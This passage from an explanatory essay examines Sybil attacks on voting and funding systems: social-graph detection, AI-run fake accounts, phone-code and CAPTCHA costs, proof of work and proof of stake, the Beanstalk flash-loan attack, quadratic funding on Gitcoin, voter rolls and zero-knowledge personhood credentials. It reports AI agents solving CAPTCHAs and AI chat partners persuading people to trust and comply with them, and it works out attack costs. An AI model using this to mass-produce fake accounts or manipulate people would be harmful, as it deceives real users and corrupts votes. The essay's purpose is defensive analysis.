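SybilRank lets an operator pick several trusted members, or seeds, from every known community, and this worked well enough on Tuenti to be useful. But it would bring back a central authority, which would have to know of every community, since one without a seed could look like a cluster of Sybils. Alvisi and colleagues add that a seed close to an attack edge may push some Sybils to the top of the ranking, and they know of no strong guarantee against this. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the seeds can gradually replace distant attack edges with closer ones.

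### Are attack edges still scarce?

People readily accepted friend requests from fake accounts even before AI could run the accounts. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) cites a test by Arun Vishwanath, who sent friend requests from fake Facebook profiles to students at a large university. 18% accepted immediately, 30% declined, and the rest had not decided after two weeks. At an 18% acceptance rate, an attacker would need about 56,000 requests to get 10,000 attack edges. If 500 fake accounts each sent ten requests a day, that would take less than two weeks. An operator can slow the attack by limiting requests, but the limit also slows real newcomers.

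The same paper offers some evidence that detection can still work when real users accept a fairly high share of Sybils' requests. In its simulations, a quarter of real users accepted every request from a Sybil and the others accepted none. Sybils made up about a tenth of the network and copied the friendships of real users. When the attacker concentrated on people who had already accepted such requests, two existing detectors ranked a random Sybil as more suspicious than a random real user 88% and 93% of the time. The researchers then let the operator send test requests to 1% of the real users. If a trusted user turns down fake requests, anyone whose request that user has accepted is probably real, and the operator can test that person next. With these tests, the detectors' scores rose to 95% and 97%.

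These results are more encouraging for a moderator deciding which accounts to inspect first than for an election. The detectors began with a sample of accounts that the researchers had already labelled as real or fake, and an election organiser would have to get such labels some other way. Even without the test requests, a simple classifier using only basic measurements of each account's position in the network scored between 97% and 100%. The simulated Sybils were therefore probably easier to spot than a careful attacker's would be.

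AI can also make the Sybil region more convincing. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* notes that generative AI can produce realistic pictures, biographies and posts, and argues that this makes the graph more valuable as evidence, because the recipient still decides whether to accept a request. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes AI agents that also build the graph. They form communities with similar interests, with dense links inside each community and sparser links between them. This may confuse detectors that look for unnatural clusters, but it only improves the part of the network that the attacker already controls, and copying a real network had much the same effect in 2013. AI is a more serious threat to the defence if it can persuade real people to connect with fake accounts and stay connected.

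The most direct evidence on that comes from a small experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), in which participants chatted with an AI partner and a human partner and reported significantly more trust in the AI. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that when the partners made a request after about a week of conversation, 46% complied with the AI's and 18% with the human's. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of 22 participants could tell which, but they had already trusted it. In another experiment, reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants chose to follow an AI bot even though they partly realised that it was artificial.

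An attacker can also impersonate a real person in the network. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026) asked 30 people to check profiles that supposedly belonged to someone they knew. Twenty-eight accepted a counterfeit that had taken little effort to make, although participants accepted only 2% of profiles that clearly belonged to somebody else. A rule that people should only accept friends they know would not have kept these counterfeits out.

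Some evidence points the other way. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be either human or automated. The awards did not make users more active, and could make them less active when a bot explained that the award was the result of a lottery. The researchers conclude that people may resist simple manipulation, but not necessarily bots that can hold a conversation. Platforms also remove some AI accounts. In Wired's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*, a journalist describes making an AI agent the chief executive of a start-up. The agent did well on LinkedIn until the platform banned it.

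None of these studies measured how often people accept friend requests from AI-run accounts, so it is uncertain how much AI affects the number of attack edges. Its effect on their cost is easier to reason about. Liu and colleagues assumed that an attacker with a monthly budget of R pays E per month to keep up each friendship, which allows R/E attack edges at a time. They already mentioned chatbots as a way to keep up friendships in 2015. Suppose the monthly budget is $10,000. If a person charges $10 a month per friendship, the attacker can afford 1,000 attack edges, or about 10,000 Sybils under SybilLimit. If a language model costs ten cents a month per friendship, the attacker can afford 100,000 attack edges, enough for the Sybils to equal a million honest members in number. These prices are invented, but language models have clearly made conversation much cheaper.

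On an ordinary social network, then, it is no longer safe to assume that attack edges are scarce, and the RenRen fakes suggest that it wasn't safe before. The usual reply is to count only strong ties, either by checking who regularly interacts with whom or by asking users to name the people they trust most. But regular interaction is the easiest thing for a chatbot to supply. Asking users is better, though not perfect. In a survey for Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 31% of people who used AI for social and emotional purposes considered their chatbot a friend. Ties that people form face to face are still hard to fake in large numbers, and some schemes for verifying unique people require such meetings. But a network of only those ties has fewer edges, so it would probably mix more slowly, and more real people would have too few friends to get onto the roll.

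## Can votes be tied to something scarce?

Friendships, money, phone numbers and computing power hold an attacker back only while they are hard to get. A system can require some of a scarce resource for each account and give every account one vote, which relies on nobody getting enough of the resource to open many accounts. Or it can weight votes by how much of the resource each voter holds, so that opening more accounts gains nothing.

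### What a phone number costs

Many sites text a code to a phone number before they open an account. The site charges nothing, but the user needs a SIM card, which costs money. Vendors run banks of thousands of SIM cards, receive the texts and sell the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a 2025 paper in Science, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The average prices below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The other columns show the cost of codes for the 21 extra votes in the club of 100 members, and for a million votes.

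| Country | One code | 21 codes | A million codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $103.53 | $4.93 million |
| Australia | $3.24 | $68.04 | $3.24 million |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.46 | $260,000 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.10 | $100,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.68 | $80,000 |

Not every code works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one large vendor and over 90% of the time with codes from another. If the buyer also pays for the failures, a 26-cent code costs $1.24 per working account at the lower success rate and at most 29 cents at the higher one. A very large order would probably also raise the price. In the month before national elections, the price of codes rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp.

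Even so, the $4.2 million that the broadband industry spent on its FCC campaign would have bought about 16 million US codes at the average price, nearly twice the number of fake comments the campaign produced.

Governments can make the codes more expensive. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules, and in April 2025 the UK banned SIM farms. But higher prices in one country help a site only if it refuses numbers from cheaper countries. A more expensive SIM card also adds little to the cost of each account, because one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms.

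IP addresses are a worse measure. A home connection that uses IPv6, the newer address format, usually comes with 2⁶⁴ addresses, while a mobile carrier may put thousands of customers behind a single older address. If each address got one vote, the household could cast as many votes as it liked, while all the customers behind that address would share one.

### Puzzles that programs can solve

A CAPTCHA is meant to make each account require human effort. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested people and AI agents on 20 types of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of them, and *CaptchaMind* (2026) puts the best agents of that time at around 40%. In October 2026, *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reported 46.8% on the same benchmark with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a different set of puzzles, *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) measured 56.8% for GPT-5.4, 59.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 84.2% for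 an open model that the researchers had trained for the task. These models are no longer the newest, so the figures probably understate what an attacker can do now.

A program that fails about half the time can still create accounts, because it can try again. With a success rate of 46.8%, it needs about 2.1 attempts per account, compared with 1.07 for a person. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) compares the running costs of earlier systems, which range from $2.40 to $13 per 100 puzzles. At the lower price, a million accounts would cost $24,000. Meanwhile, about seven of the club's 100 members would fail on their first try, and a member who cannot see the pictures might never pass.

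### A fee high enough to deter

An organiser could drop these proxies and charge a fee, f, for each account. If an attacker needs N extra accounts to guarantee a result worth V to them, the attack is profitable whenever N × f is less than V. To make it unprofitable, the fee has to be at least V/N.

Suppose 100,000 people vote, 52,500 to 47,500, and the result is worth $500,000 to someone on the losing side. Overturning it takes 5,001 extra votes. If each account is verified with a US phone code, those votes cost about $1,300. To make the attack unprofitable, the organiser has to charge about $100 per account.

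Everybody has to pay that fee. Wagman and Conitzer's voting rules assumed that a person's first vote was free, but an organiser who cannot tell people apart doesn't know which votes are first votes. If the majority includes more poor people, and one in ten of its voters can't or won't pay $100, it shrinks to 47,250 and loses to the 47,500. The fee then stops the fraud but produces the same winner the fraud would have. The size of the fee depends on V and N, and neither reflects what voters can afford.

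Several US states once charged a fee to vote, called a poll tax, which kept many poor and Black citizens from voting. A constitutional amendment banned the tax in federal elections in 1964, and the Supreme Court struck it down in state elections in 1966.

Refunding the money afterwards doesn't help much, because a poor voter still has to find $100 in advance. The attacker gets the $500,100 back and loses only the interest, about $2,100 for a month at 5% a year. Waiving the fee for poor voters would be fairer, but the organiser would then have to check that nobody claims the waiver twice, which is the same problem as checking that nobody votes twice.

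### Proof of work

Bitcoin weights votes by computing power. It has no bank to decide which payment came first when somebody tries to spend the same coin twice, so the computers in the network settle it by a kind of vote. Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the currency, rejected giving each IP address one vote because this "could be subverted by anyone able to allocate many IPs". The method that Nakamoto chose instead, proof of work, runs as follows:

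1. People broadcast their payments, and each competing computer, or miner, gathers the new ones into a block.
2. The miner adds the hash of the previous block and a number of its own choosing, then hashes the whole block. If the result doesn't begin with enough zeros, the miner changes the number and tries again.
3. A miner that succeeds broadcasts the block and collects a reward in new coins.
4. The other miners check the payments in the block. They vote for it by starting work on a block that follows it.
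5. If two chains of blocks compete, everyone follows the one that took more work.

Nakamoto described proof of work as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote", which is no longer a good description. A miner's voting weight depends on how fast it computes hashes, and specialised mining machines do that far faster than any CPU. But a miner still gains nothing from Sybils, because dividing one machine among 100 keys doesn't change the total chance of finding the next block.

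Douceur objected to one-off tests because an attacker can pass one, then use the same machine to pass again under another name. Bitcoin's proof of work also solves this problem, because miners have weight only while they keep working. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so miners cannot start early, and work on an old block doesn't count towards a new one. A machine mining for 1,000 keys would therefore have only a thousandth of its speed for each.

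An attacker who wants to reverse a payment has to redo the work on its block and on every later one while the honest miners keep adding more. Nakamoto calculated that someone with 10% of the computing power has less than one chance in 1,000 of doing this once five more blocks have followed, which takes about 50 minutes. For the same odds against someone with 45%, the recipient would have to wait for 340 blocks, or more than two days. An attacker with over half of the power eventually succeeds, but can do far less than a majority in an ordinary election, because other nodes reject invalid payments and the attacker can only take back their own recent ones.

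### Proof of stake

Proof of stake weights votes by coins instead of computing power, which saves most of the electricity. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on Solana, a large blockchain. Owners lock up coins and assign them to a validator, a computer that votes on blocks. About every 0.4 seconds, the system picks one validator to propose a block, and each validator's chance of being picked is proportional to the coins assigned to it. The other validators vote on the block, with their votes weighted the same way. Anyone with more than a third of the total coins locked up can halt the system, and anyone with more than two thirds controls it. After about two days, the system pays new coins to the validators that voted, which keep a commission and pass the rest to the owners.

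A coin can back only one validator at a time, so splitting coins among many accounts doesn't increase their total voting weight. The owner's continuing cost is what the coins could have earned elsewhere, plus the risk that their price falls while they are locked. The lock has to last, because if a system counts coins at a single instant, an attacker needs to hold them only for that instant.

### A billion dollars for one transaction

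Beanstalk, a system on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a coin meant to be worth one dollar, made this mistake. It gave people who deposited coins voting power over its rules and funds. An emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal one day after its submission.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to Beanstalk that would give the attacker its deposits, waited a day, and took out flash loans of about $1 billion. A flash loan must be repaid within a single transaction, or the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral to guard against default. In that transaction, the attacker deposited the money, received more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the deposits and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept nearly $80 million. At the usual fee of 0.09%, borrowing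 $1 billion would have cost about $900,000.

The usual defence is to count the coins that each voter held at a moment before voting began, so coins borrowed later through a flash loan don't count. Compound, a lending system, did this in 2020, and common voting software now includes it. Many systems also wait some days between a vote and its execution, so that people can react. Beanstalk reopened in August 2022 without automatic execution. Coin holders voted elsewhere, and a group who held keys to a shared wallet carried out the results.

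An attacker can still borrow coins for longer. At 5% a year, one day's interest on $1 billion is about $137,000, less than the fee for the flash loan. But an ordinary lender would want collateral for the $1 billion.

### Why the weight has to be proportional

Suppose an account's voting weight depends only on how many coins it holds, and nobody should be able to change the total weight by splitting coins among accounts or pooling them in one. Let an account with one coin have weight w. Someone with n coins could put one in each of n accounts and have a total weight of n × w. If a single account with n coins had less weight than that, its owner would gain by splitting it. If it had more, n people with one coin each would gain by pooling. So its weight must be n × w, and someone with a thousand times as many coins must have a thousand times the weight.

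*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves a more general version, in which each miner's reward may also depend on the others' computing power. Only one rule treats miners alike, pays out the whole reward, and makes neither splitting nor pooling profitable. It gives each miner a share of the expected reward equal to their share of the computing power. The theorem is about rewards, but in Bitcoin a miner's expected share of the rewards equals their chance of adding the next block, which is the weight of their vote. Rewards proportional to the square of each miner's power would prevent splitting, but two miners with five units each would raise their combined score from 50 to 100 by merging. Square roots would remove the gain from merging but make splitting profitable.

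A vote of this kind is immune to Sybils because it does not count people. In the club of 100, a member with more money than the other 99 together would win every vote, and a member with no money would have no vote.

*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a permissionless blockchain could become more equal over time, with many people taking part and the richest having little more power than someone further down, such as the median participant. This is possible if running several nodes costs one person more than it costs several people to run one each, a difference the paper calls a Sybil cost. The system could then pay rewards in proportion to the square root of each node's power. The power of the poor would grow at a faster rate than that of the rich, and the Sybil cost would keep the rich from profiting by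 splitting their power among several nodes.

Registration fees, puzzles, phone codes and CAPTCHAs are not Sybil costs in this sense, because ten nodes require ten of them whether the nodes belong to ten people or one. Charging someone more for a second node requires knowing that it is their second, and Kwon and colleagues knew of no open blockchain that could do this without a trusted party. Without a Sybil cost, rewards must be proportional to power if everyone is to gain from taking part and nobody is to gain from splitting their power among nodes or delegating it. The power of rich and poor participants then grows at the same average rate, so the gap between them remains.

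Luck could close the gap between rich and poor participants, but the chance is tiny. In one calculation, a participant starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power, and no one can add more than a tenth of the richest's starting power in a round. The chance that the two ever become equal is below about 1 in 100,000. The gap was even wider in one real Bitcoin pool, where the largest miner had about 16,000 times the power of the median one. The theorem assumes that everyone reinvests profits at the same rate. Real people don't, but the poor would have to consistently reinvest at a higher rate than the rich to overturn the conclusion, which is unlikely.

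### Who holds the weight

Power is even more concentrated than ownership, because small holders pool what they have. A miner with a millionth of Bitcoin's computing power would find a block about once every 19 years. Most people would prefer a small regular income, so miners join pools that share the rewards. Chen and colleagues proved that if miners dislike risk and each reward goes to a single winner, no rule that treats miners alike and pays them anything can prevent both splitting and pooling. Paying every miner a share of every block's reward would remove risk as a motive for pooling.

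A 2026 table from Hashrate Index gives Foundry 26.6% of Bitcoin's computing power, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, so these three pools have a majority. The shares may understate the concentration. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) found that several smaller pools sent out work very similar to AntPool's, and probably passed it on under their own names. If those pools and AntPool are counted as one, six producers made more than 95% of the blocks, compared with less than 65% for the six largest pools in May 2017. The pools don't own most of this power, though. Fortune (2026) reported that Foundry doesn't mine at all, and its members could take their machines elsewhere if it misbehaved.

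On Solana, about 20 validators hold the third of the stake needed to halt the system. Control of the staked coins looks even more concentrated. Sokoto and colleagues counted roughly 600,000 accounts that assign coins to validators and found that 10 to 17 of them control a third of the total. Some of the 17 are exchanges or funds that manage coins for many customers, so the figure reflects control rather than wealth. But several accounts hold almost exactly five million coins each, which suggests that one owner may have split a larger sum, though the list of accounts cannot confirm this.

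Solana also combines proportional weight with a flat charge. Every validator pays about the same for its votes and equipment, around $250 every two days at March 2026 prices, but its income grows with the coins behind it. At times, up to 45% of validators ran at a loss. The number of validators fell from 1,397 to 775 in 15 months. Most of those that left were unprofitable at the time, while the largest validators stayed.

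Ethereum has the same problem. Jiang, Yeo and Wen (2026), in *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship*, cite earlier studies that found power concentrated among a small number of validators. Lido, the largest staking service, had 23.4% of the stake in February 2026, or about 8.7 million coins (*Your Loss is My Gain*, 2026). That was down from 32% in June 2022, when Fortune (2022) reported concerns about Lido's share.

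Giving power to people with a lot to lose has some merit. Nakamoto argued that a miner with most of the computing power should find it more profitable to follow the rules than to destroy the value of the currency. Jiang and colleagues modelled an attack in which some validators shut out the rest to take their rewards. They found that the largest validators, taken together, can expect to earn less by joining the attack than by behaving honestly, because those left outside the coalition lose everything. These are good reasons to trust large holders with a shared record of payments, but they don't apply to a vote on how to divide a budget, where a rich voter can gain at a poor one's expense without damaging anything they own.

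### Votes that grow more slowly than money

Quadratic voting is meant to let people express how much they care while limiting the power of the rich. Casting v votes on a question costs v² credits, so the first vote costs one credit, the second three more and the third five more. Someone who spends 100 credits gets 10 votes, and someone who spends 10,000 gets only 100.

Because votes grow with the square root of the credits spent, a voter can gain votes by splitting credits across accounts. Someone with 100 credits gets 10 votes from one account, but 100 votes from 100 accounts that each spend one credit. In general, n accounts that share B credits evenly get √(nB) votes, √n times as many as one account would. If the organiser gives every account its own 100 credits, an attacker with 100 accounts gets 1,000 votes.

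Charging for accounts doesn't fix the rule. Suppose a credit costs one dollar and each account costs f dollars. Someone with B dollars who opens n accounts has B − nf left for credits and gets √(n(B − nf)) votes. Spending half the money on accounts gives the most votes, B/(2√f). At 26 cents per account, $100 buys about 98 votes and $10,000 buys about 9,800. The cheat's votes are again proportional to the money spent, while an honest voter's grow only with its square root.

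The fee has to be at least a third of a voter's budget to make even a second account unprofitable. Stopping a cheat with $100 takes a fee of $33, but stopping one with $10,000 takes a fee of $3,333. Nobody with only $100 could vote at that higher fee.

### Matching donations on Gitcoin

Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to donations. A sponsor adds money to what people give, favouring projects with many donors over those with a few rich donors. To find a project's total funding, the sponsor adds up the square roots of its donations and squares the sum. The sponsor then pays the difference between that total and the donations.

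If one person gives $1,000, the total is (√1000)² = $1,000, so there is no match. If 100 people give $10 each, the total is (100 × √10)² = $100,000, and the match is $99,000. The formula sees only accounts, so one person who splits $1,000 among 100 of them gets the same result. In general, splitting a donation D equally among N accounts gives a total of

(N × √(D/N))² = N × D

and a match of (N − 1) × D. Each further account adds D to the match, and costs the attacker 26 cents.

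Sponsors usually scale the matches down to fit a fixed pool, so the attacker's gain comes out of other projects' matches. Suppose the pool is $10,000, and an honest project has 100 donors who gave $10 each. An attacker gives $1,000 to their own project, so they get that money back. If they give it from one account, their project gets no match and the honest project receives the whole pool. If they split it evenly across 100 accounts, which cost $26 in phone codes, the two projects qualify for equal matches and each gets $5,000.

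Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has run such rounds since 2019 and has faced this problem throughout. Some donors used many accounts to raise the match for their own project. Others did so hoping that cryptocurrency projects would later give free coins to early donors, and didn't much care where the match went. In some rounds, Gitcoin's reviewers flagged thousands of accounts as probable Sybils.

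Gitcoin's early defences gave a larger match to donors who had verified a phone number or linked other accounts. In 2022 it introduced Gitcoin Passport, which scores each donor on several pieces of evidence, such as an established account on another site or a check by an identity service. This makes a fake donor more expensive to create, because it needs a whole collection of evidence instead of one phone code. But an attacker can still pay for fake donors, and an honest newcomer without accounts elsewhere has to gather the same evidence.

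Gitcoin also changed the formula to cap how much any two donors can draw from the pool together across all projects. Such a cap is possible because the match is a sum over pairs of donors, since (√a + √b)² − a − b = 2√(ab). Unrelated donors rarely support the same list of projects, so the cap hardly affects them, while an attacker's accounts tend to hit it quickly. A later version also discounts donors who give in similar patterns, which penalises real communities that support the same causes.

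The cap reduces the gain from each pair, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of accounts. With a cap of $1 per pair, 100 fake donors make 4,950 pairs and can draw up to $4,950, and 200 can draw up to $19,900. Gitcoin therefore still has to find out which donors are different people.

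## How do governments give each person one vote, and what goes wrong?

Gitcoin has no list that shows which of its donors are different people. For an election, a government draws up such a list, the roll, and puts officials in charge of it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. People register by giving a name, a date of birth and an address, and by showing that they are eligible. In some countries, officials copy the roll from a population register instead.
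2. Officials look for people who appear twice, often because they have moved, and remove the extra entry.
3. When a voter arrives, a poll worker finds the name in the poll book, which is the polling place's copy of the roll, and marks it off.
4. The voter fills in an unnamed ballot in private and drops it into a box with everyone else's.

The marks show who voted and the ballots show what people voted for, but nothing connects a ballot to a voter. The number of ballots should also match the number of marks. In the club of 200 where 100 people voted, 21 extra ballots looked like somewhat higher turnout. With a poll book, the club would find 121 ballots but only 100 marks. To hide the fraud, someone would also have to mark off 21 members who hadn't voted, and an auditor could ask those members whether they had.

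### Counting keys in Estonia

Estonia does much the same with signing keys. The state issues identity cards with a chip that holds a signing key, and a certificate ties the key to the holder's unique personal code. To vote online, a person's computer encrypts the ballot and the card signs it. The election system checks the signature, reads the code from the certificate and looks it up on the voter roll. People can vote online more than once, but only the last ballot counts. Officials remove the signatures before anyone decrypts the ballots, so the decrypted votes are not attached to names.

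The personal code lets the system count voters rather than keys. An Estonian can have one key on a card and another on a phone, but both certificates contain the same code, so the system treats them as one voter. Someone could still generate 21 more keys, but no certificate would tie them to 21 other codes. Limiting each person to one vote therefore depends on the officials who assign the codes. Secrecy also depends on officials, because anyone able to decrypt the ballots while they are still signed could see how each person voted.

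### How many Americans vote twice?

The United States has no national voter roll. Each state keeps its own, and people who move to another state often stay on the old state's roll. Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Cross-State Strategic Voting* that 3% of US voters are registered in two states.

*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) provides the best measurement of how many people vote twice. It uses 126 million vote records from the 2012 presidential election. Public files leave out social security numbers, so the team could match records only by first name, last name and date of birth. About three million pairs matched, but most were records of two different people.

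To find out how many, the team took voters with the same name and birth year and calculated how many would share a birthday by chance. Suppose 300 voters named John Smith were born in 1970. They make 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 pairs. If birthdays fell evenly over the year, one pair in 365, or about 123, would share one. If the file has 125 such pairs, about two of them are probably double votes. In general, the estimate is

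(m − pairs × q) / (1 − q)

where m is the number of pairs that share a birthday and q is the chance that two different people do. Real birthdays are not evenly spread. Many women named June were born in June, and many named Josefina on March 19, the name day. Allowing for such patterns reduced the estimate by about a quarter.

In the 104 million records with the most reliable data, 763,133 pairs matched, and the team attributed 21,724 of them to double voting. Scaled up to all 129 million votes, that is about 33,000 double votes, or 1 in 4,000.

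This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that every record of a vote is correct. In 2004 a woman in South Carolina signed the poll book on her son's line by mistake. He had moved to North Carolina and voted there, so the records showed him voting in both states. Goel and colleagues calculated that an error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. They compared poll books with electronic records in Philadelphia and found that 1% of people with no mark in the book had an electronic record of voting. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about 1 in 13,000. However, the rate comes from one city, and the comparison could not detect mistakes in the poll books.

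Even at 1 in 4,000, double votes are far rarer than fake comments were at the FCC, where they made up four fifths of the total, but they could still matter in an extremely close race. Florida decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes out of about six million. At 1 in 4,000, there would have been about 1,500 double votes, enough to decide the result if a little over two thirds went to the same candidate. At 1 in 13,000, there would have been about 460, too few to decide it even if they all went to the same candidate.

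The method finds people who vote twice under their own names. It would miss someone who registered a second time with an invented name or birth date. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think routine checks against other state databases reduce it.

People registered in two states can also gain influence without voting twice. Dahl and colleagues estimate that about 317,000 votes in 2020 came from people who chose which state to vote in. They tended to choose swing states, where a vote is more likely to matter, and states that automatically mailed them a ballot. The net effect was small because supporters of both parties did it.

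### What a purge would cost

One response to double registration is to delete one of the two entries. Indiana passed a law requiring local officials to cancel a registration if its name and birth date matched those on a newer registration in another state.

Goel and colleagues tested this idea on data from a group of states that compared their voter rolls. Before the 2012 election, the group sent Iowa 100,140 matching pairs. In 34,900 of them, both states had the last four digits of the voter's social security number. The digits differed in about a quarter of these pairs, so those were different people. Each of the other 25,987 pairs was almost certainly one person registered in both states.

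Only seven of those 25,987 pairs produced two votes. In another 2,542, the person voted once, using the older registration. This can happen when someone moves away, registers elsewhere and later returns. Deleting the older entry would therefore have affected more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. The same calculation for 2014 gives about 220.

Those figures assume that officials know the two entries belong to one person. A rule that matched only names and birth dates would also delete the registrations of different people who share both. Across all 34,900 pairs, it would have deleted registrations used to cast 5,696 legitimate votes, or about 800 for each double vote. Some of these voters could have registered again in time. The ratio is also uncertain because it rests on only seven double votes, and double voting may be rarer in states that compare rolls. But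 even with ten times as many double votes, the rule would have affected about 80 legitimate votes for each one.

### People missing from the roll, and people added to it

People without identity papers never get onto a roll that requires them. Ford argues that people should be able to regain their right to take part even after losing their documents, belongings and memory. A roll that relies on papers can't offer this. A national election may exclude foreigners deliberately, but an online community that relies on state-issued papers may exclude people it wants to include.

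Certificates don't stop officials from adding invented people to the voter roll, because the issuer's signature is just as valid on an invented person's certificate. Governments can clearly create false identities, since they already do so for some intelligence officers and protected witnesses. It is much harder to establish how often officials pad the roll this way, because they control the records that would show it.

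Outsiders can compare the size of the roll with a census, or visit a random sample of the people on it. If 5% of the names are invented, a sample of 200 is almost certain to include some. If only 0.5% are, the sample has a 37% chance of missing them all. When auditors don't find a voter at home, they must work out whether that person has moved or never existed. These checks can expose large-scale padding but not the few hundred names that might decide a close race. They also require officials to let outsiders see the roll.

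### Voting without showing a name

In Estonia's system, voters identify themselves and trust officials to separate the names from the ballots. With a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, voters can prove they are on the roll without giving their names or showing which entry is theirs.

The system also has to detect when the same person votes again. It does this with a nullifier, a code that is always the same for one credential in one election. *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (Buterin, 2025) describes a common design, which a club could use as follows. Each member's phone picks a secret number s and calculates its hash, H(s). The club's secretary accepts one hash from each member and publishes the list. When Ann votes on the annual fee, her phone calculates her nullifier, H(s, "fee"), and sends it with her ballot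 and a proof that the nullifier comes from a secret whose hash is on the list. The proof also covers the ballot, so nobody can attach it to a different ballot.

Suppose the club later elects a chair. With the codes shortened to four characters, the nullifiers might be:

| Member | Vote on the fee | Election of the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7F3A | C209 |
| Ben | 51DE | 08B7 |

If Ann votes twice on the fee, 7F3A appears twice and the club rejects the second ballot. She can still vote for the chair, because her code for that vote is new. Nobody without her secret can tell that 7F3A and C209 belong to the same person, or that either belongs to Ann. Someone who invents 21 more secrets cannot vote with them, because the hashes of those secrets are not on the list.

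The equation for checking a signature, SB = R + hA, helps explain how Ann can prove that she is on the list without pointing to her entry. Suppose the list contains only two public keys, Ann's A₁ = s₁B and Ben's A₂ = s₂B. Ann's phone makes a proof in four steps:

1. It fakes Ben's half by picking h₂ and S₂ at random and calculating R₂ = S₂B − h₂A₂. The equation S₂B = R₂ + h₂A₂ then holds, although Ann doesn't know Ben's secret.
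2. For Ann's half, it picks a random r₁ and calculates R₁ = r₁B.
3. It hashes R₁, R₂ and the ballot together to get h, and sets h₁ = h − h₂.
4. It calculates S₁ = r₁ + h₁s₁, using Ann's secret.

Anyone can check that both equations hold and that h₁ + h₂ = h. To fake a half, Ann must choose its h before its R. But h₁ and h₂ must add up to a hash that depends on both R₁ and R₂, so she can choose only one h in advance and must know at least one of the two secrets. The finished halves look alike, so nobody can tell which one she faked. Further equations of the same kind can tie a nullifier to the same secret. This proof gets longer as the list grows, but newer methods keep proofs short even for millions of voters.

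Each member's phone has to choose its own secret, because an issuer who knew the secrets could calculate everybody's nullifiers. If Ann votes, then reports her phone lost and registers a new secret, she gets a new nullifier and can vote again. The club therefore has to close the list before voting starts, and a member who loses a phone after that but before voting cannot vote.

Nullifiers also remove a check that poll books provide. If the secretary adds 21 secrets of their own to the list, they can cast 21 extra votes with valid proofs. An auditor can't ask the people who supposedly voted whether they did, because nobody knows who they are. A system that hides more about voters therefore depends more on the honesty of whoever keeps the roll.

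### Credentials that show only personhood

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed using this kind of cryptography well beyond elections, mainly because AI accounts are becoming hard to tell from human ones. A personhood credential shows a website that its holder is a real person without showing which one. The proposal has two requirements:

- **Credential limits.** An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and credentials expire or require regular checks, so that stolen or transferred ones are less useful.
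- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** The holder has a different pseudonym on each site. Nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer share all their records.

Adler and colleagues note that Estonia's card serves a different purpose from a personhood credential, because it does not hide which holder is acting. A state could use an existing register to issue personhood credentials, for example by offering one to everyone with a tax number. The proposal assumes that AI can neither enrol in person nor forge the cryptography. How long the cryptography stays safe depends on its algorithms, so issuers need to be able to replace them.

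A government may not need to issue anything new, because many passports and identity cards already have a chip containing data that the government has signed. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity*, Cerezo Sánchez (2019) proposed limiting how many blockchain nodes one person can run by having people prove in zero knowledge that they hold such a document. Governments would supply the trusted identity check that Kwon and colleagues found missing from open blockchains. Cerezo Sánchez counted 3.5 billion electronic identity cards and one billion electronic passports. Even if nobody had both, more than three billion people, many of them children, would have had neither.

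Relying on passports also means relying on whoever prints them. Buterin warns that a hostile intelligence agency could print millions of fake identities to swing an unofficial online election. The risk would be most serious for a government's opponents if they organised a vote using that government's passports.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) makes these ideas more rigorous. It combines personhood credentials from trusted authorities with relationship credentials, which people issue to one another as evidence of reputation and real-world contact. The paper first defines an ideal system, run by a perfectly honest referee, that resists Sybils and keeps a person's activities unlinkable. It then presents efficient protocols designed to achieve the same result. Uniqueness still comes from the authorities, so the framework cannot make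 up for an authority that certifies invented people. Such people might stand out because they have few relationship credentials, but they can also vouch for one another.

### Europe's digital wallet

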